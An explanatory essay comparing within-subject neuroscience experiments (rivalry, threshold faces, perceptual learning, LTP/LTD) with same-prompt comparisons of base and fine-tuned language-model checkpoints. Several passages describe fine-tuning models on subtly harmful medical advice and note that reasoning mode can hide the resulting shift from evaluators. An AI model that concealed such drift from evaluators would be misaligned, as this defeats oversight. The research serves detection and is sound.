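# Same-input comparisons of model checkpoints, modelled on within-subject experiments in neuroscience

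## What is being compared when a brain or a model serves as its own control?

A within-subject design measures the same subject under two or more conditions and compares the subject with itself, whereas a between-subjects design gives each condition to a different group of people or animals. Neuroscientists like within-subject designs because brains differ from one another in many ways unrelated to the experiment. They often keep the stimulus the same as well. For example, a volunteer looks at the same faint image many times but reports seeing it on only some trials, so the image cannot explain differences in neural activity between the trials where it was seen and those where it wasn't.

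Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also seem suited to within-subject comparison. Further training changes a model's behaviour, and developers can keep copies from before and after. If both copies get the same text, the text cannot explain a difference in what they do. It is much less clear whether the comparison can also show which of the changed numbers inside the model produced the new behaviour, and the answer depends on exactly what has stayed the same.

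### Comparing a subject with itself

Suppose person i scores sᵢ + a under condition A and sᵢ + b under condition B, plus some noise in each score. Here sᵢ stands for everything stable about that person, such as eyesight, skill or skull thickness. Subtracting one score from the other removes sᵢ and leaves a − b plus noise, so the experimenter can't mistake a difference between people for a difference between conditions. This is what Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, meant by a subject serving "as his own control".

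The subtraction also makes the estimate more precise. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) gives an invented example with ten people, each measured once under A and once under B. The within-person differences average 8.7, with a standard error of 0.67. If the same twenty numbers came from twenty different people, the average difference would still be 8.7, but the standard error would rise to about 0.79. The gain is small here because these ten people are much alike, and it grows as subjects differ more from one another.

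The subtraction cannot remove the effects of changes in the subject between the two measurements. If people perform a motor task under quiet noise on Monday and loud noise on Wednesday, two days of practice will look like an effect of the noise. Greenwald sorts such order effects into practice, sensitization (subjects notice that the conditions vary and start guessing at the purpose) and carryover (one treatment is still acting when the experimenter measures the next). Counterbalancing, or giving different subjects the conditions in different orders, helps with practice effects, but it fails if a treatment affects practised subjects differently from unpractised ones.

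The usual remedy for carryover is to wait. One protocol for a trial of weak electrical brain stimulation, *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on Hand Dexterity in Multiple Sclerosis*, leaves three weeks between blocks of treatment in case the first block has temporarily altered the brain. Waiting doesn't help when a treatment alters the subject permanently. Li and colleagues rule out the crossover design for such treatments, giving a vaccine as an example. Learning raises the same difficulty, so the problem also applies to further training of a language model, which is a kind of learning.

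### From text to activations to more text

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In the standard architecture, the transformer, each layer does two things, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out. An attention module moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the numbers at each position separately. Both add their results to a running total. Leaving out some rescaling, and writing h for the running total and ℓ for the number of the layer,

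h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention_ℓ + MLP_ℓ.

The values the network computes along the way, including h, are its activations, and they are different for every text. The weights are the numbers that the layers multiply the activations by, and they stay fixed once training ends. The formula implies that the activations at layer 20 depend on the weights of layer 20 and of all the layers below it.

After its last layer, the network gives a probability for every possible next token. To generate text, a program picks one token, usually by a random draw from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Each token therefore depends on the model's history, which is everything already in its context, including the prompt and all the tokens generated so far. Two runs that begin with the same prompt can pick different tokens at the first random draw, and their histories then differ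 from that point on.

### Fine-tuning, and a washout that works

Training adjusts a model's weights in small steps to make the tokens of the training text, or outputs that earn a reward, more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a narrower set of data, starting from weights that already work. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one point in this process. We write θ₀ for the weights of the base checkpoint, before fine-tuning, and θ₁ for those of the fine-tuned checkpoint. The weight change is Δθ = θ₁ − θ₀.

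In full fine-tuning Δθ has as many entries as the model has weights, which for GPT-3 meant 175 billion. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper way, low-rank adaptation, that many experiments on checkpoints now use. It freezes a weight matrix W₀ and learns only a correction to it, which it forces to be the product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + PQ.

In GPT-3, W₀ can measure 12,288 by 12,288, which gives it about 151 million entries. With a rank of 4, P has four columns and Q has four rows, for a total of 98,304 entries. Either P or Q starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. Hu and colleagues cut the size of a saved GPT-3 checkpoint from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes in this way. They also point out that subtracting PQ recovers W₀.

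Even after full fine-tuning, the experimenter can undo the treatment by loading the saved base checkpoint, which is a more complete washout than any drug trial achieves. There are also no practice effects if each prompt starts with an empty context, because running a prompt doesn't change the model's weights. Since the base checkpoint is still available after fine-tuning, the experimenter can test it before, after or alongside the fine-tuned one.

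That leaves fewer routes for carryover, and Schulz (2026) had to close several of them in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*. The experiment borrows the yoked design from animal-learning research, in which two dogs receive the same electric shocks but only one can end them by pressing a panel. An old objection is that the dogs are different individuals and that the shocks always fit the behaviour of the dog with the working panel better. Schulz replaced the dogs with identical copies of one small language model. Both copies received the same rewards during training, but the rewards depended on only one copy's answers. Both then learned a new task.

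Before that second task, Schulz emptied the prompt to remove every trace of the first task from the context. Schulz also reset the optimizer, the training algorithm, because it keeps running averages from earlier steps, and rescaled certain weights whose size affects how fast a network trains but not its output. Any remaining difference in learning speed had to come from the rest of the weights. In all eight pairs, the copy whose rewards had followed its answers learned faster.

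Schulz's experiment is the most direct application of an animal experiment's design to language models, but it is hardly evidence of an established school of research. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) recommends neuroscience methods in general terms for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) makes a similar case for neuroscience's conceptual frameworks. Researchers do compare checkpoints on shared prompts, which they call model diffing. But treating base and fine-tuned checkpoints as one subject measured twice, with all the precautions that implies, is best read as a proposal about method.

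### Three claims of rising strength

Let x be the input text and B(θ, x) a number that measures the behaviour of a model with weights θ on that text. B might be 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, or the probability of a refusal. The behavioural shift on x between checkpoints with weights θ₀ and θ₁ is B(θ₁, x) − B(θ₀, x), which experimenters usually average over a set of prompts. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) use nearly the same notation in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*, but they count a difference as a shift only when it passes a threshold chosen for the case.

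Comparing model checkpoints on the same input involves decisions about sampling and settings. Because generation is random, one model can answer the same question in two ways, so Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, first compares two samples from the same model and checks that the difference is zero. Settings such as whether the model reasons before answering also affect the comparison. Kaplan took a model that can write out its reasoning and fine-tuned it on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning switched on, a model trained on data that were three-quarters harmful gave answers indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice. With reasoning off, the same weights produced a shift in answers that grew steadily with the harmful share of the data.

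*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, because two models tend to do badly on the same questions and subtracting one model's scores from the other's removes that shared difficulty. Here each question is the subject and serves as its own control, and the arithmetic is the same as with the ten people. But a thousand questions put to one pair of checkpoints measure that pair precisely without showing what a second fine-tuning run on the same data would have done. Schulz therefore counts each pair of copies as a single observation.

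With this in hand, three claims come apart:

1. The checkpoints differ on x, meaning that B(θ₁, x) and B(θ₀, x) are not equal.
2. The difference appears at a certain place in the network, for example in the activations at layer ℓ.
3. A certain weight change, some part of Δθ, caused the difference in behaviour.

If the text, settings and random draws are all the same, only the weights differ, so the weight change Δθ as a whole caused the shift, more or less by construction. Showing which part of Δθ caused it, or which property of the training data produced that part, needs further evidence.

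An experiment by Ciaperoni and colleagues shows how much the claims differ. They fine-tuned a small model on bad medical advice and gave the base and fine-tuned checkpoints the same 93 prompts describing emergencies. The base checkpoint recommended urgent care on 29% of them. The fine-tuned checkpoint did so less often, and the 95% interval for the drop was 8.6 to 29 percentage points. A placebo fine-tune, trained in the same way on correct advice, showed no significant change. This is good evidence for the first claim, and the placebo result indicates that the shift came from the quality of the advice rather than from medical fine-tuning as such.

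Next they compared activations layer by layer. The two checkpoints were similar until the last three layers and differed most at the third from last. When they replaced the fine-tuned checkpoint's activations at that layer with the base checkpoint's, the rate of urgent-care advice rose by 11.8 points. The same replacement at an early layer produced no significant recovery. This is a strong form of the second claim because it rests on an intervention as well as a correlation.

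The activations near the top of a network carry the effects of all the changed weights below. Replacing the activations at the third-to-last layer with the base checkpoint's undoes much of the fine-tuning at once. We should therefore expect some recovery wherever the decisive weights are, as long as they are below that point. The experiment does not show that the third-to-last layer's own weights caused the shift. Testing that would require changing only those weights.

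Interpretability researchers have been having a similar argument about single models. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, take refusal as their example. If activations at some layer predict refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable there. If changing those activations changes the refusal rate, they can say what effect this intervention has on the prompts tested, but not yet that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, argue that "validation is not identification". They audited ten papers and found none with a section on the assumptions its causal conclusions needed.

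### What corresponds to what

| Experiment on a brain | Comparison of checkpoints | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | One model, before and after fine-tuning | The earlier subject remains available |
| Stimulus | Prompt x | Generated text joins the input |
| Neural state during a trial | Activations on x | Activations do not fluctuate from trial to trial |
| Synapses | Weights | Every weight is readable, and an experimenter can set it at will |
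| Report or action | B(θ, x) | Depends on settings such as reasoning |
| Washout period | Loading the saved checkpoint, emptying the context | Exact, where a washout is approximate |

Most of these loose fits favour the model, but the one in the third row is more troublesome. *Using multivariate decoding to go beyond contrastive analyses in consciousness research* (Sandberg, Andersen and Overgaard, 2014) describes contrastive analysis, in which the physical stimulus stays the same and only the experience changes. The two kinds of trial may be seconds apart. In that time the synapses stay roughly the same while the brain's state fluctuates, so the contrast is between two states of the same neural circuitry.

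A language model with fixed weights has no such fluctuation. The same text produces the same activations each time, apart from tiny rounding differences in the hardware, and randomness enters only when the next token is chosen. If the activations on x differ by more than rounding, the weights must differ. A comparison of checkpoints therefore compares the states of two slightly different models, so it is more like an experiment on learning, where the synapses change, than an experiment on perception.

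Barez and colleagues note that fine-tuning can rotate the direction in which a network represents a feature, and that a widely used family of methods for comparing checkpoints cannot distinguish a rotated feature from a new one. This makes a difference between the two checkpoints' activations at some layer harder to interpret. The checkpoints may represent different things about the prompt, or they may encode the same thing differently.

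## What has neuroscience learned by holding the stimulus fixed?

Neuroscientists have relied on fixed stimuli most heavily in research on consciousness, where they want to know which brain activity accompanies seeing a thing rather than just having it in front of one's eyes. Researchers in this field have argued for almost forty years about what a difference in neural activity means when the stimulus stays the same, and they haven't settled what consciousness is.

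The psychologist Bernard Baars set out contrastive analysis explicitly in 1988. Bachmann (2015), in *On the brain-imaging markers of neural correlates of consciousness*, describes its logic as a subtraction. The experimenter records activity on trials where a person sees the target and on trials where the person misses the same target, then takes one from the other. With r for the neural activity on a trial, x for the stimulus and E for an average over trials, the result is

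D = E[r | x, seen] − E[r | x, unseen].

Researchers hoped that D would pick out the neural correlate of consciousness, the smallest set of neural mechanisms that is enough to produce a particular experience.

In many early experiments x differed between conditions. For example, an experimenter can hide a picture shown to one eye by showing flickering patterns to the other. If the experimenter leaves out the flicker on the "seen" trials, D will include the brain's response to flicker, as Navajas, Rey and Quian Quiroga (2014) point out in *Perceptual and contextual awareness*. Matching the conditions for features such as brightness and contrast makes such a problem less likely, but an unmatched feature could still explain the result. It is safer to use a stimulus that people sometimes see and sometimes don't, and to keep it the same on every trial.

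### Rivalry between the eyes

When one eye is shown a grating tilted to the left and the other a grating tilted to the right, people usually see one grating for a second or two, then the other, and keep alternating even though nothing on the screen changes. Leopold and Logothetis (1996), in *Activity changes in early visual cortex reflect monkeys' percepts during binocular rivalry*, used this effect to look for neurons whose firing changes with the percept. They trained two monkeys to press levers to report which grating they saw.

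To check that the monkeys weren't pressing levers at random, the experimenters mixed in periods when both eyes got the same grating, so that there was a right answer. The monkeys were right more than 95% of the time. Their alternations also resembled those of people. Periods of seeing one grating varied a lot in length, but once the experimenters divided each length by the average, the spread was about the same in both species.

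They then recorded from 101 neurons. For each, they found the orientation that made it fire most, showed that orientation to one eye and the perpendicular one to the other, and aligned the firing with the lever presses. In V1 and V2, the first stages of visual cortex, 6 of 33 neurons changed their firing with the monkey's report. In V4, a later stage, 26 of 68 did. Of these 26, twelve fired most when the monkey reported their preferred orientation, six fired most when it reported the other one, and eight had no preferred orientation outside rivalry. Most neurons in these areas kept responding to a grating that the monkey apparently couldn't see.

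Logothetis (1998), in *Single units and conscious vision*, reported that about 90% of neurons followed the percept in parts of the temporal lobe where cells respond to whole objects such as faces. Researchers have found no such neurons in the relay station between the eye and the cortex. Yet *Enhanced perceptual selection of predicted stimulus orientations following statistical learning* lists that relay station among the places where brain scans or electrical signals change with the percept, so whether a region appears to follow the percept depends partly on what one measures.

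Logothetis left open whether perception arises near the top of this hierarchy, with the lower areas only supplying the raw material. The V4 neurons that follow the percept might help to produce it, or they might be receiving the outcome from higher areas, which send many connections back down. Even for the temporal-lobe neurons, he thought it unclear whether their activity was necessary or sufficient for seeing, and he called for experiments that switch such neurons on or off. Ciaperoni and colleagues' layer-by-layer comparison of two checkpoints left much the same question unanswered.

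### Faces at the edge of visibility

In rivalry, the observer's visual system determines when the percept switches, which makes it hard to study the moments just after a stimulus appears. The usual alternative is to weaken a brief stimulus until a person notices it about half the time. Navajas and colleagues showed participants a face for 57 milliseconds, followed by a masking image for 443 milliseconds. They added random visual noise to the face, and after each answer they increased the noise if the participant had seen the face and reduced it if not.

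It is easy to see why this procedure, called a staircase, settles near the halfway point. Suppose every step up or down has the same size s and the participant sees the face with probability p. The expected change in noise is then

s·p − s·(1 − p) = s(2p − 1),

which is positive when p is above one half and negative when it is below. The experimenters ran two staircases at once and switched between them at random, which makes it harder for a participant to guess how noisy the next face will be.

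A staircase alone doesn't make the seen and unseen trials comparable, because people tend to see the clearer faces. The experimenters therefore compared seen and unseen trials at the same noise level, meaning the same variance. The pictures are identical only if the experimenter also reuses the same random pattern. Electrodes on the scalp recorded three successive waves after each face: P1, an early positive wave; N170, a negative wave at about 170 milliseconds; and P2, a later positive wave. Only the N170 differed significantly between seen and unseen faces.

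*Uncovering the mechanisms of conscious face perception* (2013), the original report of this experiment, also reports that the size of the N170 on a single trial predicted the participant's answer better than chance. It further shows that two averages can differ even when the size of the response on each trial has not changed. More noise made the average N170 smaller, for seen and unseen faces alike, but on single trials the N170 was just as large. Its timing became less regular, and averaging waves that peak at different moments gives a lower and broader wave. The researchers confirmed this explanation by lining up the peaks before averaging.

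### What else differs when people see

In the crossover trials that Li and colleagues discuss, the experimenter decides who gets which treatment and when. In a threshold experiment, the experimenter sets the noise level, but the participant's answer determines which trials count as "seen". This matters because if the stimulus is identical, something else must have caused the different answers, and it will differ between the two groups of trials. We write z for the state of the brain and body just before the stimulus. Holding x fixed removes the stimulus from D, but it doesn't remove z, which probably had a large influence on whether the person saw anything.

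Brain waves on seen and unseen trials sometimes differ even before the target appears, as in a masking experiment that Bachmann mentions. A more alert or better-prepared brain is more likely to catch a faint target, which could explain the difference. But activity from before the stimulus cannot itself be the experience of seeing it.

Aru, Bachmann and colleagues (2012), in *Distilling the neural correlates of consciousness*, proposed separating D into parts. As Sandberg and colleagues explain the proposal, some activity is a prerequisite, which makes seeing more likely but is not part of it. Other activity is a consequence, such as storing what one has just seen in memory. Only the rest is a candidate for the neural correlate of the experience itself.

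Certain neurons deep in the temporal lobe respond to a particular person or object, and their firing may be a consequence of recognition. One fired to seven different pictures of Jennifer Aniston but not to 80 pictures of other celebrities, animals and places. When experimenters flash a masked picture for the same length of time on every trial, such a neuron fires if the person recognises the picture and otherwise stays quiet. But patients who have lost this part of the brain on both sides can still recognise faces they knew before the damage, even though their memory for events is badly impaired. Navajas and colleagues infer that recognition happens elsewhere and that these neurons add the memories and associations that go with it. This inference depends on the evidence from brain damage, because even a finer comparison of recognised and unrecognised trials would still have shown the neurons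 firing with recognition.

Experimenters can also try to separate the parts by changing how people come to see the stimulus. Sandberg and colleagues describe an experiment by Lucia Melloni's group in which participants sometimes knew what to expect and sometimes didn't. A brain wave at about 100 milliseconds differed between seen and unseen stimuli only when participants had no expectation. A late wave, the P300, differed only when they had to store the stimulus in memory. Activity at 200 to 300 milliseconds differed in every condition, which makes it the best candidate of the three.

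Aru, Axmacher and colleagues used a similar strategy with electrodes placed directly on the brains of patients awaiting epilepsy surgery. They made faint pictures easier to see either by making them physically clearer or by showing the patient a clear version beforehand. Both methods raised the share of pictures that patients reported seeing. Of seven recording sites in the visual cortex that responded to particular kinds of picture, six responded more when the picture was physically clearer, and none responded more when the patient had already seen a clear version. The researchers concluded that these sites tracked the stimulus rather than the patient's experience of it.

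That conclusion depends on the two methods having the same effect on experience, and they may not. In *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, Stockart, Robin and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility that having seen the picture before changed what patients reported but not what they saw. If so, the six sites could still belong to the neural correlate. Sandberg and colleagues had earlier made the general point that two conditions can produce the same share of "seen" answers without producing the same experience.

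Attention is probably the hardest of these factors to remove, because people more often see what they attend to. In *Dissociation between the neural correlates of conscious face perception and visual attention*, Navajas, Nitka and Quian Quiroga (2017) again showed faces at the threshold, but directed attention with a cue before each one. Attention and awareness changed the N170 independently, so cued attention cannot explain all of the earlier result, though it may explain some of it. Attention also varies on its own, and even with a cue it may still be slightly better on the trials when people see the face. Confidence raises a similar problem, because people are usually more confident when they have seen something.

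### Taking away the report

A person who answers "yes, I saw it" has to decide, prepare a movement and carry it out, all of which produces brain activity. In two experiments that Stockart and colleagues review, participants couldn't prepare their response early because they didn't know which movement to make until 650 milliseconds after a grating appeared. Activity in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, was still stronger for gratings they had seen. The delay separates seeing from preparing to move, but not from deciding, because participants could decide at once whether they had seen anything.

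No-report designs go further and stop asking participants what they saw. In one version, participants concentrate on a task in the middle of the screen while other images appear around it unannounced, and many people fail to notice them. The experimenter then tells them about the images and shows the same ones again. In another version, experimenters infer what participants see from their involuntary eye movements. In a third, they present stimuli at different strengths and assume that people see the stronger ones more often, but this gives up the identical stimulus, which was the purpose of the design. Stockart and colleagues think such a comparison is informative only alongside a separate experiment in which the stimulus stays the same and people do report.

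One study tested 29 patients who had electrodes implanted in their brains. Each patient saw the same sequence of faint faces three times: once pressing a button as soon as they saw a face, once answering after a delay, and once without answering. The researchers trained a program on the first set of recordings to tell seen from unseen faces. The program also worked on recordings from the delayed-answer task, in every brain region studied. When the patients gave no answers, the program could still use activity in the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, to tell stronger faces from weaker ones, but it could not do this with parietal or frontal activity.

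This is good evidence that the signal in the ventral visual cortex is more than a by-product of reporting. The failure in the other regions is weaker evidence that they play no part. Electrodes of this kind pool the activity of large populations of neurons, whereas a recording from single neurons in one patient's parietal cortex did pick up responses to touch without any report. People without a task may also pay less attention and see fewer of the faces, which makes any effect harder to find. They can also still think about what they saw when no one asks them about it, for example by silently deciding that a face was there or by starting to daydream about it.

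Researchers still disagree about whether the prefrontal cortex is part of the neural correlate of consciousness. The older problem of unequal stimuli also remains. Stockart and colleagues tabulate seven single-neuron studies in people and name only two that used the same display settings for seen and unseen stimuli.

### When the same picture is a different input

Identical settings keep the picture on the screen the same, but a neuron's input can still change. A visual neuron responds to a small patch of the scene called its receptive field, and that patch moves whenever the eyes move. In Leopold and Logothetis's monkeys, the receptive fields averaged about half a degree across in V1 and V2, roughly the apparent width of the moon, and two thirds of a degree in V4. The gratings usually measured between 0.7 and 1.2 degrees. A small drift of the eyes could therefore move part of the grating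 out of a neuron's receptive field, and the neuron would fire less even if the monkey's percept had not changed.

To address this, Leopold and Logothetis tracked the monkeys' eyes and used periods without rivalry to find where a monkey had to look for a neuron to respond strongly to its preferred grating. They then excluded rivalry trials in which the monkey looked outside that region. This controls for larger eye movements but not for small ones within the region, which could still matter if they varied with the percept.

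Logothetis recounts separate evidence that eye movements don't cause rivalry. People still experience it with afterimages, which move with the eye, and with images that an optical device holds still on the retina. But this evidence concerns the alternation in what people see. It doesn't rule out that an eye movement made a particular neuron fire more on a particular trial, so the experimenter still has to check where the animal was looking.

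When a person becomes more alert, their pupils widen and let in more light from the same screen. Arousal also changes how strongly the brain responds to that input. Bachmann therefore distinguishes the brain systems that represent particular contents from those that regulate the general level of activity, and warns that either can contribute to D. If people see more faint faces when they are alert, a region that merely becomes more active with alertness will seem to be involved in seeing faces.

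Movements that aren't part of the task cause a similar problem. When an animal shifts its posture, blinks or twitches its face, it changes what reaches its senses, and the movement itself also produces neural activity. If a mouse fidgets more on trials when it detects a faint light, the difference between detected and missed trials will include activity related to fidgeting, which may appear in areas that seem to have little to do with movement. Experimenters can film the animal and compare trials with similar movements, but this only accounts for movements that the camera picks up and they measure.

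What came before the stimulus matters too. In one no-report experiment that Stockart and colleagues review, patients watched a ring that changed contrast several times but always had the same contrast in the middle of the trial. Patients could see this middle ring if the ring before it had been fainter, but not if it had been stronger, because their visual system had adapted. The middle ring was matched across trials but the preceding ring was not, and Stockart and colleagues warn that this difference makes the neural results hard to interpret. Slow brain rhythms increased more for the visible ring, as one might expect, but fast activity oddly rose for the invisible ring and fell for the visible one.

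### Changing the activity directly

Better matching can rule out some explanations for D, but it will not show that any of the activity in D produces the percept. To test that, researchers have to change the activity and see what happens to perception. Before epilepsy surgery, clinicians often pass a weak current between electrodes in the patient's brain, and the patient may then see things that aren't there or feel sensations with no outside cause. This is much stronger evidence that the activity contributes to experience, although the current can spread to other regions through the brain's connections.

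Interventions don't always support what a contrast suggests. Stockart and colleagues report that, in recordings during surgery, neurons in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain, responded differently to faint vibrations depending on whether patients felt them. By the standards of contrastive analysis, this makes the structure a reasonable candidate for a role in conscious perception. But they also report that electrically stimulating it in patients with obsessive–compulsive disorder did not affect the patients' perception of stimuli near the threshold. The two experiments involved different patients, and an electric current is a crude imitation of normal activity, so the null result doesn't rule the structure out. However, it makes the difference in the neurons' responses look less like a cause of feeling the vibrations.

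## How has neuroscience tied learned behaviour to changed synapses?

Research on learning is a closer precedent for comparing two checkpoints than research on perception, because training changes an animal's synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. In a typical experiment, researchers record an animal's responses to a stimulus, train the animal for days or weeks, and then present the same stimulus again.

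### A better signal, or better use of the same signal

Law and Gold (2008) trained two monkeys to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving when only some of the dots moved together. The monkeys reported their choices with eye movements. During the weeks of practice, Law and Gold recorded from neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), which respond to motion in particular directions, and in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), which seem to turn that evidence into a choice. As the monkeys got better at judging weak motion, responses to the dots changed in LIP but not in MT.

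*Perceptual Learning of Motion Direction Discrimination with Suppressed and Unsuppressed MT* gives the usual interpretation, which is that learning left the motion signal in MT unchanged and improved how later areas read it out.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose neuron i in MT responds more strongly to rightward than to leftward motion by an average of Δᵢ, with independent noise of standard deviation σᵢ. Suppose also that the monkey's choice depends on a weighted sum of the responses, with weights wᵢ. The sum separates the two directions by

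d′ = Σ wᵢΔᵢ / √(Σ wᵢ²σᵢ²).

For example, four neurons might each have σ = 1, with only one carrying any information about direction (Δ = 1). If all four get equal weight, d′ is 0.5 and the best possible guess is right about 60% of the time. If the neurons respond in exactly the same way but only the informative one gets any weight, d′ is 1 and the guess is right about 69% of the time.

In a brain, the wᵢ would correspond to the strengths of connections between MT and the areas that use its signals. Law and Gold inferred a change in readout from where responses changed and where they didn't, without measuring those connections.

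Some causal evidence supports this. Neuroscience News' *Brains Are More Plastic Than We Thought* (2017) summarises an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated MT. This had little effect on subjects' perception of motion if they had trained on gratings, but after they trained on moving dots, it impaired their perception of both dots and gratings. How much the rest of the brain relies on MT therefore seems to depend on what the subject has practised.

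Other studies do find changes in sensory areas. In *Neuronal basis of perceptual learning in striate cortex*, training shifted neurons in cats' primary visual cortex towards finer patterns. The same paper cites an experiment by Zohary and colleagues in which MT neurons became more sensitive after training on motion direction, which is hard to reconcile with Law and Gold's result. In *Perceptual learning of simple stimuli modifies stimulus representations*, Adab, Popivanov and colleagues (2014) cite their earlier finding that practice with noisy gratings made single V4 neurons better at distinguishing those gratings.

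The human evidence is just as mixed. In *Increase in MST activity correlates with visual motion learning*, Larcombe, Kennard and Bridge (2017) trained people on a motion task for five days and found that those who learned more showed a larger change in activity in MST, an area next to MT. But in the experiment with suppressed and unsuppressed MT, one group improved markedly without any reliable change in visual cortex activity.

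Zhang and Tadin (2019), in *Disentangling locus of perceptual learning in the visual hierarchy of motion processing*, addressed the question without brain recordings. They trained 14 students to identify the direction in which either a grating or a plaid (two gratings laid across each other) moved. Neurons in the earliest visual areas respond mainly to a plaid's separate gratings, whereas typical MT neurons respond to the direction in which the whole plaid appears to move. Learning transferred fully between a grating and a plaid that moved in the same direction, but not to a plaid that contained the trained grating and moved in a different direction.

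Zhang and Tadin conclude that the learning most likely altered processing at the middle stage, around MT. However, a better readout of unchanged MT neurons could produce the same pattern of transfer, so their results conflict less with Law and Gold's than they first seem to.

The most recent of these experiments suggests that part of the disagreement comes from assuming that when an area's response changes, its own wiring has changed. In *Specific expertise from diffuse feedback*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained two monkeys to find a line of aligned bars hidden among randomly tilted ones, for 15 days with the line in one orientation and then for six more with it rotated by 90 degrees. They recorded from the same small patch of V4 throughout.

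In the first 95 milliseconds after the picture appeared, V4's ability to distinguish the line from random bars stayed flat throughout training. Between 95 and 500 milliseconds, it improved steadily with training, fell sharply when the line was rotated, and then recovered with practice. The monkeys' accuracy followed the same course. In the monkey with enough orientation-selective recording sites for the comparison, the improvement was about as large at sites that responded most to other orientations (55%) as at sites that responded most to the line's orientation (60%).

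Guo and colleagues argue that training strengthened representations in higher areas, which then sent a stronger signal back to V4. They acknowledge that timing alone can't prove this, and faster or stronger attention may be part of the explanation. But if they are right, V4 responded differently after training mainly because synapses outside V4 changed. Neuroscientists can't rule out higher areas as the source of a change in a lower area, whereas higher layers in a transformer reading a fixed text can't affect lower ones.

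### Change without learning

Neural responses can also change when behaviour doesn't. In *Different dynamics of performance and brain activation in the time course*, people practised a visual task, and over the first few weeks both their performance and the activity in the matching part of their primary visual cortex increased. Performance then levelled off, while the activity fell back to where it had started. Scans taken only before training and long afterwards would have missed the change in activity.

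Representational drift is a more gradual change that needs no new training. Over days or weeks, an individual neuron may stop responding to one thing and start responding to another, even though the animal performs a familiar task as well as before. Drift isn't equally strong everywhere. Gobbo and Cattaneo (2020), in *Neuronal Activity at Synapse Resolution*, describe recordings in which neurons in visual cortex kept their preferred orientations for at least 27 days. They also note that synapses turn over as the brain replaces proteins and loses spines, the small bumps on a neuron that receive most of its excitatory connections. The original pattern of strengthened synapses may therefore fade while the memory survives.

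This makes a simple comparison of before and after unreliable. Write the change in the responses of a group of neurons as L + d, where L comes from learning and d from drift. If d is random, averages zero and is unrelated to L, the expected squared size of the change is

E‖L + d‖² = ‖L‖² + E‖d‖².

The second term is positive even if the animal has learned nothing. To estimate it, the experimenter needs subjects who get the same two measurements but no training. Larcombe and colleagues scanned such a group twice.

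A saved checkpoint doesn't change over time, but any fine-tuning run will change its weights, including in ways unrelated to the behaviour under study. The nearest counterpart to an untrained control group is therefore the placebo fine-tune that Ciaperoni and colleagues trained on correct medical advice, although it controls for ordinary training rather than the passage of time.

### Four tests

Synapses can become stronger or weaker for a long time after a burst of activity. Neuroscientists call these changes long-term potentiation (LTP) and long-term depression (LTD), and most of them think that such changes store memories. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, set out four tests of this idea that Martin and colleagues had proposed:

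1. Detectability: learning should produce measurable changes in the strength of synapses.
2. Mimicry: making the same changes in an untrained animal should give it the memory.
3. Anterograde intervention: preventing the changes should prevent learning.
4. Retrograde intervention: interfering with the changes after learning should erase the memory.

Researchers have detected synaptic changes after many forms of learning, but most of the evidence tying these changes to learning comes from experiments that block them. *Synaptic Ensemble Underlying the Selection and Consolidation of Neuronal Circuits during Learning* (Hoshiba, Wada and Hayashi-Takagi, 2017) describes one such experiment on the NMDA receptor, a protein that many synapses need to strengthen. A drug that blocks the receptor prevented both long-term potentiation (LTP), a lasting strengthening of synapses, in the hippocampus and the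 learning of places that depends on the hippocampus. But the drug acts on many synapses at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matter. Abraham and colleagues find very little evidence that mimicry, which means creating a memory by changing synapses artificially, is possible.

### Switching a fear memory off and on

Nabavi, Fox and colleagues (2014), in *Engineering a memory with LTD and LTP*, avoided the problem of selectivity by choosing the synapses in advance. They used a virus to make neurons in the hearing regions of rats' brains sensitive to light. These neurons connect to the lateral amygdala, which rats need in order to learn to fear a sound. The researchers then activated this one pathway with flashes of light from an optical fibre above the amygdala, instead of playing a tone.

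At first, ten flashes a second had no effect on the rats' behaviour. After the rats received the flashes together with foot shocks, the flashes alone made them press a lever for a reward less often, which was the measure of fear. Rats that received the flashes and shocks at separate times did not show this fear.

The researchers tested whether the synapses had changed by measuring currents through two types of receptor in slices of the amygdala. The ratio of the two currents, which rises when a synapse strengthens, averaged 4.4 after paired training, 2.1 after unpaired training and 2.4 with no training. The unpaired rats were a control much like a placebo fine-tune, since they received both the light and the shocks, but not paired together.

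The researchers next set out to undo the change. In 12 trained rats, they flashed the light once a second for 15 minutes, a pattern known to weaken synapses. A day later the test flashes no longer caused fear. Five bursts at 100 flashes a second, a pattern that strengthens synapses, brought the fear back by the following day. The researchers then weakened the pathway again and strengthened it again, with the same results. Each rat was its own control, and the test flashes were the same every time. Ordinary forgetting or drift could hardly explain why the fear disappeared after each weakening and returned after each strengthening.

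Recordings from ten anaesthetised rats confirmed that the light worked as intended. The slow pattern reduced the pathway's response to 82% of its starting level on average and the fast pattern raised it to 118%, while the test flashes left it almost unchanged.

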